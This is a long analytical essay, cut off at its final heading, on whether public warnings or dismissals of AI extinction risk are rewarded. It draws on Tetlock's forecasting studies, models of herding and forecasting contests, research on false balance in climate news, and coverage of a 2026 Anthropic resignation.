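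Lennard's own account weakens her argument. She writes that the heads of the major AI companies signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023, and that opposition to the industry's existing harms has grown since. If anyone meant the warnings to distract from those harms, they have not worked well.

The argument about regulation is better, because rules often favor large companies. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in audits and paperwork. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25 percent. The large company might accept the expense to get rid of a competitor. But if the law applies only to the largest developers, they bear the cost and the start-up benefits.

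The proposals that industry leaders made during 2026 differed in which companies they would burden. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops inside the leading companies, which would mostly burden those companies. Small developers have more reason to worry about two other proposals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund, and Elon Musk suggested that competitors review each other's new models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to leaving control to "a handful of entities".

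Huamani's article also shows that not everyone in the industry has an interest in alarm. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Huang of Nvidia said no new laws were needed. A slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, so a listener who discounts Amodei's warning because of his company's interests should discount Huang's reassurance too.

### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has long worried about AI, answered the critics in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be incredibly dumb.

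On outside experts, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who now campaign about the danger. They shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun, who is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

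This is good evidence that the worry did not start as corporate marketing. It does not quite show that outsiders are as worried as insiders, because that would require a matching survey of company staff, and Alexander cites none. Hinton is also an awkward example of an unaffiliated expert, since he worked at Google until 2023. Academics have incentives too, since professors like attention and some of the rewards Ng lists, such as being visible and seeming relevant, are open to anyone.

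Alexander has stronger evidence that the belief came first. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. He did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate, which is close to what he proposed nine years later.

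Amodei also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who presented OpenAI's executives with a plan for labs to form a coalition. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to how they could raise more money and win. This is one participant's memory, but it suggests at least one executive saw no commercial advantage in the idea. But OpenAI had much less of a market to protect in 2017.

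Weiss-Blatt inadvertently supports Alexander here. To show how far a small community has spread its fears, she quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where Yudkowsky's ideas circulated early. Habryka says the forum's ideas reached OpenAI's founding team and heavily influenced leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If so, many of these people probably brought their fears to the industry rather than inventing them to sell products.

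Selection by reward is still possible. Investors and journalists could have favored founders who sincerely believed that their technology was dangerous, because it sounded powerful, just as drug companies picked out Joel Morganroth. A company can also profit from a fear that its chief executive has held since 2013. Alexander's argument is therefore convincing against the claim that the executives made up their fears, but weaker against the narrower claim that fear is good for business.

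However, there is little evidence that fear is good for business. Swoboda and colleagues found no sign that talk of extinction drives investment, and Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. A few days of share prices are weak evidence, especially for companies that may care more about private investors or future regulation, but the fall does count against the claim that the warnings were meant to boost stocks.

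In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) acknowledge that Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI may have self-serving reasons to back a slowdown, but think that dismissing AI's dangers could still be catastrophic.

### What critics of AI have lost

If alarm is rewarded, people who dissent from it should be penalized. The writer Baldur Bjarnason published a critical book about AI that sold moderately well, but says the experience has "honestly been brutal" and that he will probably need a few years to recover financially. He attributes this to the book lacking the "opportunity multipliers" of other subjects, presumably the talks, consulting and job offers that can follow a book. Ben Werdmuller, who quotes him, adds that his newsletter loses subscribers when he criticizes AI, and that most of the lucrative job openings he sees involve AI in some way.

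These are two people's accounts of their own incomes, and neither can know what would have happened if they had written about something else. More importantly, criticizing AI products is not the same as dismissing AI catastrophe. Employers who want enthusiasm for AI could be just as put off by someone who says it will kill everyone, and might be delighted with someone who says it is useful and perfectly safe. If anything, Bjarnason's story supports the view that reassurance pays more than alarm.

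People who raise the alarm have taken financial risks as well. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI when he left in 2024, which could have cost him $2 million in equity, and that Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Their money was at risk because they had worked for the companies they were warning about, not because the public dislikes warnings. An outside skeptic has no such equity to lose.

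Some climate and pandemic scientists say they were penalized for dissenting from alarm. Comparable cases are harder to find among well-known AI skeptics. In the autumn of 2026, *Fortune*, VentureBeat and *Prospect* published articles dismissing the extinction warnings. Alexander publicly challenged Pinker to a debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, but then replied at length in *Quillette* with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Less famous skeptics may do worse. A junior researcher who loses an invitation for doubting the danger may never find out why, and the press is unlikely to cover it.

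## The view that confidence is rewarded whichever way it points

A third view is that editors and audiences reward boldness and conflict, and don't much mind which side a bold opinion supports. This fits the fact that tobacco companies paid for doubt, while readers of *The Guardian* preferred an article about AI killing everyone to one about the wonders it might perform. A television debate about AI needs one guest who is sure of catastrophe and another who is sure there is nothing to fear, so a guest who puts the risk at 7 percent and sees merit on both sides is harder to use. Most of the evidence for this view comes from politics and economics, where people can check many forecasts within a few years.

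### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing experts' predictions and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 experts whose work included commenting or advising on politics and the economy (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them, both inside and outside their specialties.

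A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. According to jasoncollins.blog's *Expert Political judgment*, the experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Tetlock compared these ratings with what happened and with forecasts from non-experts and simple statistical rules.

A confident expert can easily score worse than a rule that uses no knowledge. A standard way to score forecasts adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A rule that gives each of three outcomes one chance in three always scores 0.67. An expert who puts 90 percent on a favorite and 5 percent on each alternative scores 0.015 if the favorite comes true and 1.715 if it doesn't. To beat the rule, this expert's favorites must come true more than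 about 62 percent of the time.

Tetlock's experts frequently did worse than that rule and barely outperformed well-informed non-experts. Their accuracy depended mostly on how they thought. Tetlock borrowed a distinction between foxes, who draw on many ideas, and hedgehogs, who interpret everything through one favorite theory. The hedgehogs were more confident than the foxes but usually less accurate.

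In a passage quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise*, Tetlock wrote that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who worked far from the limelight. In another passage, reproduced in *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, he reported that experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). The second correlation accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation between experts, so plenty of cautious experts were famous. Tetlock also thought that overconfident experts both attract attention and seek it out.

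The study provides less support for the claim that direction doesn't matter. The Long Now Foundation (2007) reported that optimists were no more or less accurate than pessimists, although Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* mentions a weak link between accuracy and experts' optimism about human potential. But these findings are about accuracy, and showing that the media reward both directions equally would require comparing the fame of equally confident optimists and pessimists.

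Tschoegl offers some direct evidence from the six years he spent in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for fund managers who were clients of a Swiss bank. They couldn't read everyone, so they wanted a few sources that would show them both the most likely outcome and the range of possibilities. He and Armstrong sum up the managers' habits as a rule of thumb: consult four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog. A hedgehog whose forecasts become more moderate turns into a redundant fox and loses the job.

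Clients often asked Tschoegl whether a forecast was his own opinion or the bank's, and he thinks they would have ignored a forecaster who didn't believe the forecast. In that market, sincere extremists had an advantage over people feigning extreme views, so the rewards selected people who already held such views rather than shifting people's views toward the extremes. This is one economist's recollection, though, and fund managers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they have more reason than television viewers to hire a fox as well.

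### What later work adds

Commentators have often exaggerated how badly Tetlock's experts did. jasoncollins.blog's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* points out that they clearly beat Berkeley undergraduates. The economist Bryan Caplan adds, in Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, that Tetlock excluded much of what the experts agree on by leaving out questions they would have found dumb. Caplan concludes that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, not about the core findings of their fields. Whether AI will cause human extinction is plainly a controversial question, while the warming of the planet is a core finding.

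Research on extreme predictions supports Tetlock's account of hedgehogs. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts published in *The Wall Street Journal* to argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Forecasters who overreact to the evidence predict extreme events more often, so they also correctly predict more of these rare events. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* applies the result to both stock market surges and crashes. Tetlock similarly told WNYC Studios in *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs would be overrepresented among the most farsighted predictors of the last 50 years, but that they are less accurate overall than foxes.

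### Safer to be wrong in company

Boldness is not always rewarded, and *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gives a reason to stay with the crowd. In its model, two managers decide one after the other whether to make an investment. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which managers are smart. Employers judge them by their choices and by how the investment turns out. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) explains the key assumption that smart managers see a piece of the same truth while the others see unrelated noise. Agreement is therefore a sign of being smart, even when both managers turn out to be wrong.

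Suppose half of all managers are smart. The smart ones all see the same clue, which is right 80 percent of the time, and the others in effect flip a coin. If each manager follows their own clue, an employer should estimate the chance that the second manager is smart as follows:

| | The first manager agreed | The first manager disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The second manager was right | 65 percent | 53 percent |
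| The second manager was wrong | 46 percent | 13 percent |

A mistake is disastrous for a manager who makes it alone but does almost no harm if others make it too. If the second manager's clue contradicts the first manager's choice, the two clues cancel out, and the second manager has an even chance of being right. Dissent then leads to an average estimate of 33 percent. Copying the first manager keeps the estimate at 50 percent, even if employers expect the copying and so learn nothing from it. The second manager therefore does better to copy, and the public never learns of the private clue.

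*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that herding can also arise when smart managers see independent clues, so it should be more common than Scharfstein and Stein thought. The herd can form around any opinion. A machine-learning researcher who cared only about looking competent would have been wise to dismiss extinction risk in 2015, when most colleagues apparently did, but to take it seriously in a laboratory where everyone else was worried.

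### Why it can pay to stand apart

Contests create the opposite incentive. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes competitions such as *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, in which the most accurate forecaster typically gets a write-up. A forecaster who repeats the consensus and is right shares the credit with everyone else who repeated it.

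Suppose fame is worth 1 in total, and the forecasters who turn out to be right share it equally. A newcomer can become the tenth member of a consensus or be the only dissenter. The newcomer thinks the consensus is 80 percent likely to be right.

- Joining is worth 0.8 / 10 = 0.08.
- Dissenting alone is worth 0.2 / 1 = 0.2.

The newcomer does two and a half times as well by dissenting, despite thinking that the dissent is probably wrong. In general, if the consensus would have *n* members and is right with probability *p*, dissenting alone pays whenever

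1 − *p* > *p* / *n*

With ten members, a forecaster should dissent unless the consensus is at least 91 percent likely to be right, and with a hundred, the threshold rises to 99 percent.

In this calculation, a forecaster who disagrees with the other nine gains 0.2, whether by being skeptical when they expect a catastrophe or by raising the alarm when they don't. This assumes that the public is equally impressed by either success.

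The incentive to dissent weakens as more forecasters dissent. If all ten agree on the 80 percent figure, a second forecaster also gains by defecting, but a third doesn't. With eight in the consensus and two dissenters, each forecaster has an expected reward of 0.1, and nobody gains by switching. The panel then divides in the same proportion as the odds, so a viewer can learn the right probability by counting the forecasters on each side, but not by hearing only the most quotable dissenter.

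In Ottaviani and Sørensen's own model, forecasters predict a number, such as economic growth, by combining public information with private evidence. An honest forecaster weights each according to its precision. If the private evidence is *r* times as precise as the public information, its weight should be

honest weight = *r* / (1 + *r*)

but in the contest the forecasters give it

contest weight = (√(*r*² + 4*r*) − *r*) / 2

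If a forecaster's own evidence and the public expectation are equally precise (*r* = 1), an honest forecaster gives the evidence a weight of 50 percent, while one competing in a contest gives it about 62 percent. Suppose the public expects 2 percent growth and the forecaster's evidence points to 4 percent. The honest prediction is 3 percent, but in a contest the forecaster will announce about 3.2 percent. A forecaster whose evidence points to zero growth will exaggerate by the same amount in the other direction.

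Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, tested a combination of the two incentives on 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth published in *Business Week* between 1972 and 2004. They estimate that the forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 27 percent, when the honest weight was 13. A pure contest would have produced a weight of about 32 percent, so the forecasters seem to have cared much more about standing out than about staying safe. But the researchers acknowledge that forecasters who sincerely overrated their own evidence would produce the same pattern.

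Even a modest penalty for being wrong alone can cancel the reward for dissent. If the newcomer loses *L* for being wrong alone and nothing for being wrong in company, dissent is worth 0.2 − 0.8*L*. This falls below the 0.08 from joining once *L* exceeds 0.15, about a seventh of the prize. A television pundit may face a smaller penalty, but a young scientist who needs a permanent job probably faces a larger one. Marinovic and colleagues cite evidence that older and more established economic forecasters make more extreme predictions, as one would expect if they have less to fear.

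The incentive to exaggerate also depends on a person's current standing. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2 percent the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference. Prizes like these encourage people to gamble on extreme probabilities. But *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that a forecaster who is already far ahead may report less extreme probabilities than they believe to protect the lead. Contest incentives should therefore favor bold claims most among people with little reputation to lose.

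### When nobody awards the prize

Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that everyone eventually sees the outcome. This is reasonable for economic growth and fairly reasonable for pandemics, since someone who said in early 2020 that the coronavirus would be no worse than flu could be proved wrong within months. The assumption fits the long-run effects of climate change much less well, and human extinction hardly at all. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to credit a lone alarmist who had predicted it, and until then people can always tell a lone skeptic that it is still to come.

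If the question has only a 5 percent chance of being settled while anyone remembers the forecasts, the expected reward for joining falls from 0.08 to 0.004 and the reward for dissenting from 0.2 to 0.01. Dissenting still has the higher expected reward, but both rewards are now so small that almost any other, such as the approval of peers, would outweigh them. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if nobody could observe the outcome, forecasters who cared only about their reputations would always repeat the accepted view. They also cite evidence that financial analysts herd more when forecasting further ahead. On this reasoning, experts should be especially conformist about distant catastrophes.

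Attention is the other obvious reward, and talk-show guests get it long before anyone can check their forecasts about 2100. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that an expert who wants a lot of media attention should not be diffident. If ten people share the attention for a familiar opinion and one person gets all of it for a novel one, joining is worth 0.1 and dissenting is worth 1, regardless of the probability of being right. A forecaster who was 99 percent sure of the consensus would have joined it in the original contest, but would gain by dissenting in this one.

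The view that confidence is rewarded in either direction therefore still holds without the prize, but it is less reassuring. Contests at least sometimes reward people for being right, whereas a market that pays immediately for novelty can support both a skeptic and an alarmist indefinitely, even if neither is right about anything.

The view that direction doesn't matter is more clearly wrong when a funder wants a particular answer. Suppose a funder with a stake in the consensus adds 0.15 to the reward for endorsing it. The newcomer then joins the consensus, because the reward for joining is now 0.23 and the reward for dissenting is 0.2. If the funder prefers the dissenting view instead, the reward for dissenting rises to 0.35. The same calculation applies whether the funder is a coal company or a donor worried about AI.

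Stock analysts' employers can profit from optimistic forecasts, which help win banking business and encourage trading. Marinovic and colleagues cite a finding that analysts with a record of optimism had more successful careers than other analysts who were equally accurate. In their own model, adding a reward for bias causes more distortion when public information is poorer. If the same holds for catastrophic risk, a funder's preferences should distort expert opinion about advanced AI more than about whether the planet is warming, because much less public evidence constrains what experts can say about AI.

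## Who gets airtime

News stories that quote one expert from each side of a dispute give members of the smaller side much more attention than members of the larger one, even though the practice seems fair. Suppose 100 experts study a danger and 3 of them dismiss it. If every story quotes one dissenter and one mainstream expert, each dissenter appears on average in a third of the stories and each mainstream expert in about 1 percent, a difference of about 32 times.

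This is an extreme case of false balance, or giving two sides equal room when the evidence or the experts are far from equally divided. Real newspapers balance only some of their stories. If a fraction *b* of stories quote one expert from each side and the rest quote two mainstream experts, the ratio of the dissenters' visibility per head to the mainstream experts' is

(*b* / 3) / ((2 − *b*) / 97)

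If only 10 percent of stories quote both sides, dissenters still appear about 1.7 times as often per head as other experts. The two groups reach parity at 6 percent. More generally, if each story quotes two people, they reach parity when the share of balanced stories is twice the dissenters' share of the experts.

An expert who cared only about getting quoted could make the same calculation. If there were already three dissenters, a mainstream expert would get more airtime by becoming the fourth whenever more than about 8 percent of stories quoted both sides. The advantage shrinks as more people join the dissenters, as it does in a forecasting contest.

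A good newspaper shouldn't necessarily aim for parity, because readers can't judge a dissenting argument they never hear, and the three dissenters may have more new things to say than any three of their colleagues. The calculation only shows how much attention a dissenter can expect.

### Counting climate contrarians

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, counted how often the press named 386 climate contrarians and 386 climate scientists. They used Media Cloud, an open database of news sites and blogs, and analyzed about 100,000 articles on climate change from 2000 to October 2016. They stopped there to keep the US presidential election from distorting the counts. The result depends heavily on which people and outlets they included:

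| People compared | Outlets | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 on each side | All | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians, 49 percent |
| 386 on each side | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians, 0.8 percent |
| 224 published academics on each side | All | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians, 5 percent |
| 224 published academics on each side | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists, 38 percent |

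The published academics are the 224 contrarians with at least one research article on climate change and the 224 most-cited scientists. Petersen and colleagues describe the gap between the two groups across all outlets as 1 percent, but their own counts give about 5 percent.

The contrarians' large overall lead came from outside the mainstream press. The 30 mainstream outlets, which include *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and Fox News, published about a tenth of the articles. In the other outlets combined, contrarians led by 57 percent. Petersen and colleagues conclude that new media are crowding out professional journalism. But they counted a post on an obscure blog the same as a front-page story in a national newspaper, so their totals don't measure how many people heard from each side.

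A few celebrities dominate the coverage of both groups, with the most visible people on each side appearing in more than 1,000 articles. The median contrarian appeared in 22.5 articles, more than four times as many as the median scientist, who appeared in 5. This gap is much larger than the gap between the two groups' totals.

The totals include articles that name a contrarian only to dismiss what the person said, so some of that coverage was not a reward. Petersen and colleagues examined 2,256 articles from six large news organizations to see how each person appeared. Reporters were more likely to mention contrarians in passing or quote them on something other than science, while scientists more often explained the science or wrote the article themselves. Only about 7 percent of the articles featured members of both groups, though the share was 12 percent at *The Wall Street Journal*. Balanced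 reporting was probably more common than this, since a reporter could have quoted someone on neither list.

The search method may also have inflated some counts. *Juxtaposition of climate change contrarians and scientists in the media* (2019), which describes the data, reports that the researchers searched for each person's name together with the word "climate". The contrarian list includes executives and politicians, so the results could include remarks about the business climate.

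### How the lists decided the result

The main weakness of the study is how it chose the two groups. The contrarians came from three sources:

- speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science;
- lead authors of a contrarian report produced with Heartland;
- people profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation.

Contrarians get onto lists like these by being publicly active. The scientists were the 386 people with the most citations in climate change research, and a scientist can collect thousands of citations without ever talking to a reporter. The contrarians would therefore probably get more press even if editors had no preference for them.

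The climatologist Judith Curry, who is on the contrarian list, makes a related complaint in *The latest travesty in 'consensus enforcement'* (2019). She objects to comparing contrarian politicians and journalists with working scientists, and suggests comparing them with Al Gore and Greta Thunberg instead. A list of 386 prominent campaigners would probably get far more coverage than the 386 most-cited skeptical scientists, but that comparison would show just as little about whether editors prefer alarm.

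Curry also considers DeSmog a partisan source and says the list includes a scientist, Scott Denning, who strongly supports the mainstream view and spoke at a Heartland conference to defend it. She has an obvious personal stake, but these are reasonable objections. Petersen and colleagues had themselves named the mixture of professions as a limitation.

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) later clarified in *Addendum* that showing only that the contrarians had more media visibility, or that the scientists had more authority in science, would be "tautological" given how they selected the groups. They say their real finding comes from comparing publicity and scientific achievement together. By their figures, the published contrarians averaged about 15 media articles per research publication, compared with about 1 for the top scientists.

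Dividing media articles by publications doesn't solve the problem, because it combines two biases. Choosing contrarians for their public activity raises their number of media articles, and choosing scientists for their citations raises their number of publications. Petersen and colleagues also calculated the ratio for the less eminent scientists on their list, who averaged 1.7 media articles per publication, but these scientists were still among the 386 most-cited climate researchers in the world.

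According to the addendum, eight people qualified for both lists. Some were false matches between people with similar names, and a few were contrarians who had made considerable contributions to climate research. The researchers kept all eight as contrarians and say that adjusting for the overlap wouldn't change their main findings. That is probably true of the 49 percent lead. But in the mainstream outlets the contrarians led by only 19 articles, so moving one well-known person to the other list could reverse the result.

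Comparing groups of equal size probably also hides an advantage for contrarians. Petersen and colleagues think their 386 contrarians include most of the important ones, but the 386 scientists are less than 1 percent of the roughly 50,000 climate researchers in their data. If the other 99 percent rarely appear in the news, then equal coverage for the two lists means contrarians as a group are far more visible per person than climate researchers as a group. Petersen and colleagues did not count how often those other researchers appeared.

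A survey of scientists avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't start from a list of famous dissenters. Bart Verheggen and colleagues surveyed 1,868 scientists who study climate change. dana1981 (2014) reports in *New study finds fringe global warming contrarians get disproportionate media attention* that the few contrarians among them received more than their share of coverage. This supports the idea that dissent attracts reporters, although scientists who enjoy talking to reporters might also be more willing to dissent.

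Critics objected to Petersen and colleagues' conclusions as well as their methods. The paper urges editors to correct the "disproportionate attention" that contrarians receive. Wood, in *Nature Communications Creates a Scientist Blacklist*, called this a demand for censorship. An editor can decline to quote someone without censoring them, but a published count of contrarians' media appearances could plausibly lead to fewer invitations for some of them.

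### How often newspapers balance climate stories

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, studied airtime by starting with articles rather than people. They sampled 636 news stories that mentioned global warming in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 relevant to whether people contribute to the warming, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that they do and the view that natural fluctuations explain all of it. Another 35 percent presented both sides but emphasized the human contribution, and about 6 percent left the doubters out.

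If 53 percent of stories quoted one expert from each side and 3 percent of experts dissented, the formula above would give each dissenter about 12 times as much visibility as each other expert, on average. This is only a rough estimate, because Boykoff and Boykoff measured how much attention each view received and didn't count the people quoted.

Boykoff and Boykoff also measured how newspapers covered decisions about how to respond to climate change. The blog post *boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that they found a real problem in coverage of the science, but objects that they conflated the science with the question of what ought to be done. They treated the need for "mandatory and immediate action" as part of the scientific consensus, so a story that gave equal room to voluntary measures could count as biased. This is a good objection, because equal room for two climate policies is much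 easier to defend than equal room for two accounts of whether people are warming the planet.

False balance about climate science later became much less common. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, analyzed a random sample of articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90 percent represented the science accurately, 5.6 percent balanced it against contrarian views and 4.2 percent were openly contrarian. The researchers conclude that people should stop making blanket claims that balanced coverage dominates.

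The fall from 53 percent to 5.6 percent probably exaggerates the change. The two studies used different newspapers, and McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, which the earlier study left out. An article that quotes a contrarian can also count as accurate if it makes clear that the contrarian is wrong. *Beyond false Balance* (2018) points out that giving contrarians a disproportionate voice and challenging the scientific consensus do not always go together. Contrarians still get airtime when reporters quote them only to refute them, and that may be enough reward for some.

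In the simple model, 5.6 percent is just below the parity point of 6 percent, so balanced articles alone would give dissenters no advantage. But if each openly contrarian article quotes two dissenters, dissenters get about 2.5 times as much visibility per head as mainstream experts. By 2019, a newspaper trying to stop overrepresenting dissenters would have had to worry at least as much about its contrarian columnists as about reporters who quote both sides.

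Three politically right-leaning newspapers, Canada's *National Post*, Australia's *Daily Telegraph* and Britain's *Daily Mail*, with the Sunday editions of the last two, published 9 percent of the relevant articles and about 41 percent of the openly contrarian ones. A contrarian who writes for one of them probably got the opportunity because its editors like the message, and would probably keep it even if reporters stopped trying to balance opposing views.

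### Whose press releases make the news

The sociologist Rachel Wetts collected organizations' press releases about climate change from 1985 to 2013 and used plagiarism-detection software to find their wording in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today* (Brown University, *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds*, 2020). Her random sample contained 1,768 releases (Climate Social Science Network, *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds*, 2020). About 14 percent of releases that opposed climate action or denied the science got coverage, compared with about 7 percent of those that favored action.

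Only a tenth of the releases took the opposing side, so doubling their chance of coverage would raise their share of the releases that made the news to only about 18 percent. For the newspapers to use equal numbers from each side, an opposing release would have needed nine times the chance of a supporting one. The newspapers therefore favored opposing releases, but by much less than equal coverage would have required.

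Wetts attributes the difference to journalists who feel obliged to include opposing voices. Coverage also varied by sender, with business coalitions and trade associations getting coverage for about 16 percent of their releases, other organizations for about 9 percent, and organizations specializing in science and technology for only 2.9 percent. Reporters may have wanted to know what big business would do about climate policy, whether or not they were looking for a dissenting view.

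Her findings and those of McAllister and colleagues could both be right, although they seem to conflict. She found no meaningful improvement in the later years of her data, according to the journalism magazine CJR, but those data end in 2013. She also measured the success of each press release, whereas McAllister and colleagues measured the content of each article. Newspapers can describe the science correctly in nine articles out of ten and still be more likely to print a statement from an industry group that opposes a carbon tax than one from an environmental group. Many of the opponents of climate action in her study may also have accepted the science, so her result is better evidence about doubt over remedies than about contrarian skepticism.

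### What readers conclude from a balanced story

False balance can give dissenters influence as well as attention. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), John Cook and colleagues had people read articles that presented climate science with false balance, and this lowered readers' estimates of how much scientists agree. Cook and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by McCright and colleagues in which such articles also reduced acceptance of climate change and support for cutting emissions.

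Cook and colleagues also found that warning people beforehand about how balanced coverage can mislead neutralized the effect, and that first telling them how strongly scientists agree worked even better. But newspapers rarely print such a warning above a story, so readers outside the laboratory may be less protected.

Broadcasters could instead invite more mainstream experts than dissenters. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) calls this "outnumbering" and tests it, along with advance warnings, in three experiments on vaccination. If 3 percent of experts dissent, a proportional panel needs about 32 mainstream guests for each dissenter, which would be impractical. Inviting dissenters less often would have the same effect on each expert's visibility.

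### Who gets quoted on AI

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of who the press quotes on human extinction from AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), one of the closest studies, sorts news articles by the kind of AI risk they cover. This can show how much attention extinction gets, but not whether that attention goes to worried or skeptical people.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) looks at who wrote 74 Swedish articles about AI after the release of ChatGPT. Academics wrote 31 of them. No politician or representative of a nongovernmental organization wrote about long-term risk. Those who did were most often mathematicians, economists or philosophers. But one mathematician wrote all four of the articles by mathematicians, so a sample this small could overstate how worried the discipline is.

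A few people may dominate coverage in bigger countries too. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a 2019 study of 30 years of US and British news, which found that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space, an average of 7 percent each. If one of them switched from dismissing the danger to warning about it, the balance of coverage could change noticeably even if opinion among thousands of researchers hardly changed. The study also found that the press preferred industry experts to academics, which would help alarmed and dismissive chief executives alike.

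Even a good count would be harder to interpret than the climate counts, because experts really are divided about the risk from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a "massive divergence" in their views. In the survey of AI researchers that Scott Alexander cites, a large minority put the risk below 10 percent. If 40 of 100 experts dismissed the danger and each story quoted two experts, skeptics would be quoted in proportion to their numbers only when 80 percent of stories quoted one expert from each side. A newspaper that quoted a skeptic in half its stories would underrepresent them.

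Giving both sides equal room in AI coverage is therefore at most a mild case of false balance, but pairing the two extremes still leaves out the experts in between.

### After Coxon's resignation

People talking about AI and extinction got a lot of attention in September 2026. Jacob Coxon announced his September 8 resignation in seven posts on X. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts had 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation from OpenAI. That figure comes from a personal blog, and one person can account for many views, but the posts clearly reached an enormous audience.

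The press reported Coxon's resignation within hours. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on September 9 that Evan Hubinger had publicly agreed with Coxon. A Bloomberg report, published the next day in The National as *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), called the resignation the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry. The Greek edition of HuffPost was still covering it on September 19 in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026), an article on Coxon and nine other scientists who had resigned and issued warnings.

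Skeptics responded quickly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, at first passed the warning on, treating the resignation as one of the two warnings in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (2026). A day later, after Coxon told the television host Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, Marcus published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), which explained why viewers needn't worry about that. He called Coxon the "media darling of the moment" but also defended him against false rumors about his career.

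Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, published an essay during the same burst of news and then a shorter summary. He says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that statements by Anthropic employees created a "tsunami of media attention". He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence, but that trying leads them to take reckless risks.

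The timing makes it fairly clear that the alarm gave both men an occasion to write. It doesn't show how many readers they gained, and neither has published audience figures for these essays. Marcus already had a following, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* recommended him to its readers as a respected critic of AI.

His later television appearances are harder to attribute to Coxon. A meeting between technology executives and President Trump prompted PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), broadcast on September 29. By then Anthropic's chief executive had also called for a slowdown, so AI would probably have been in the news even if Coxon had left quietly.

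### Do skeptics need alarm?

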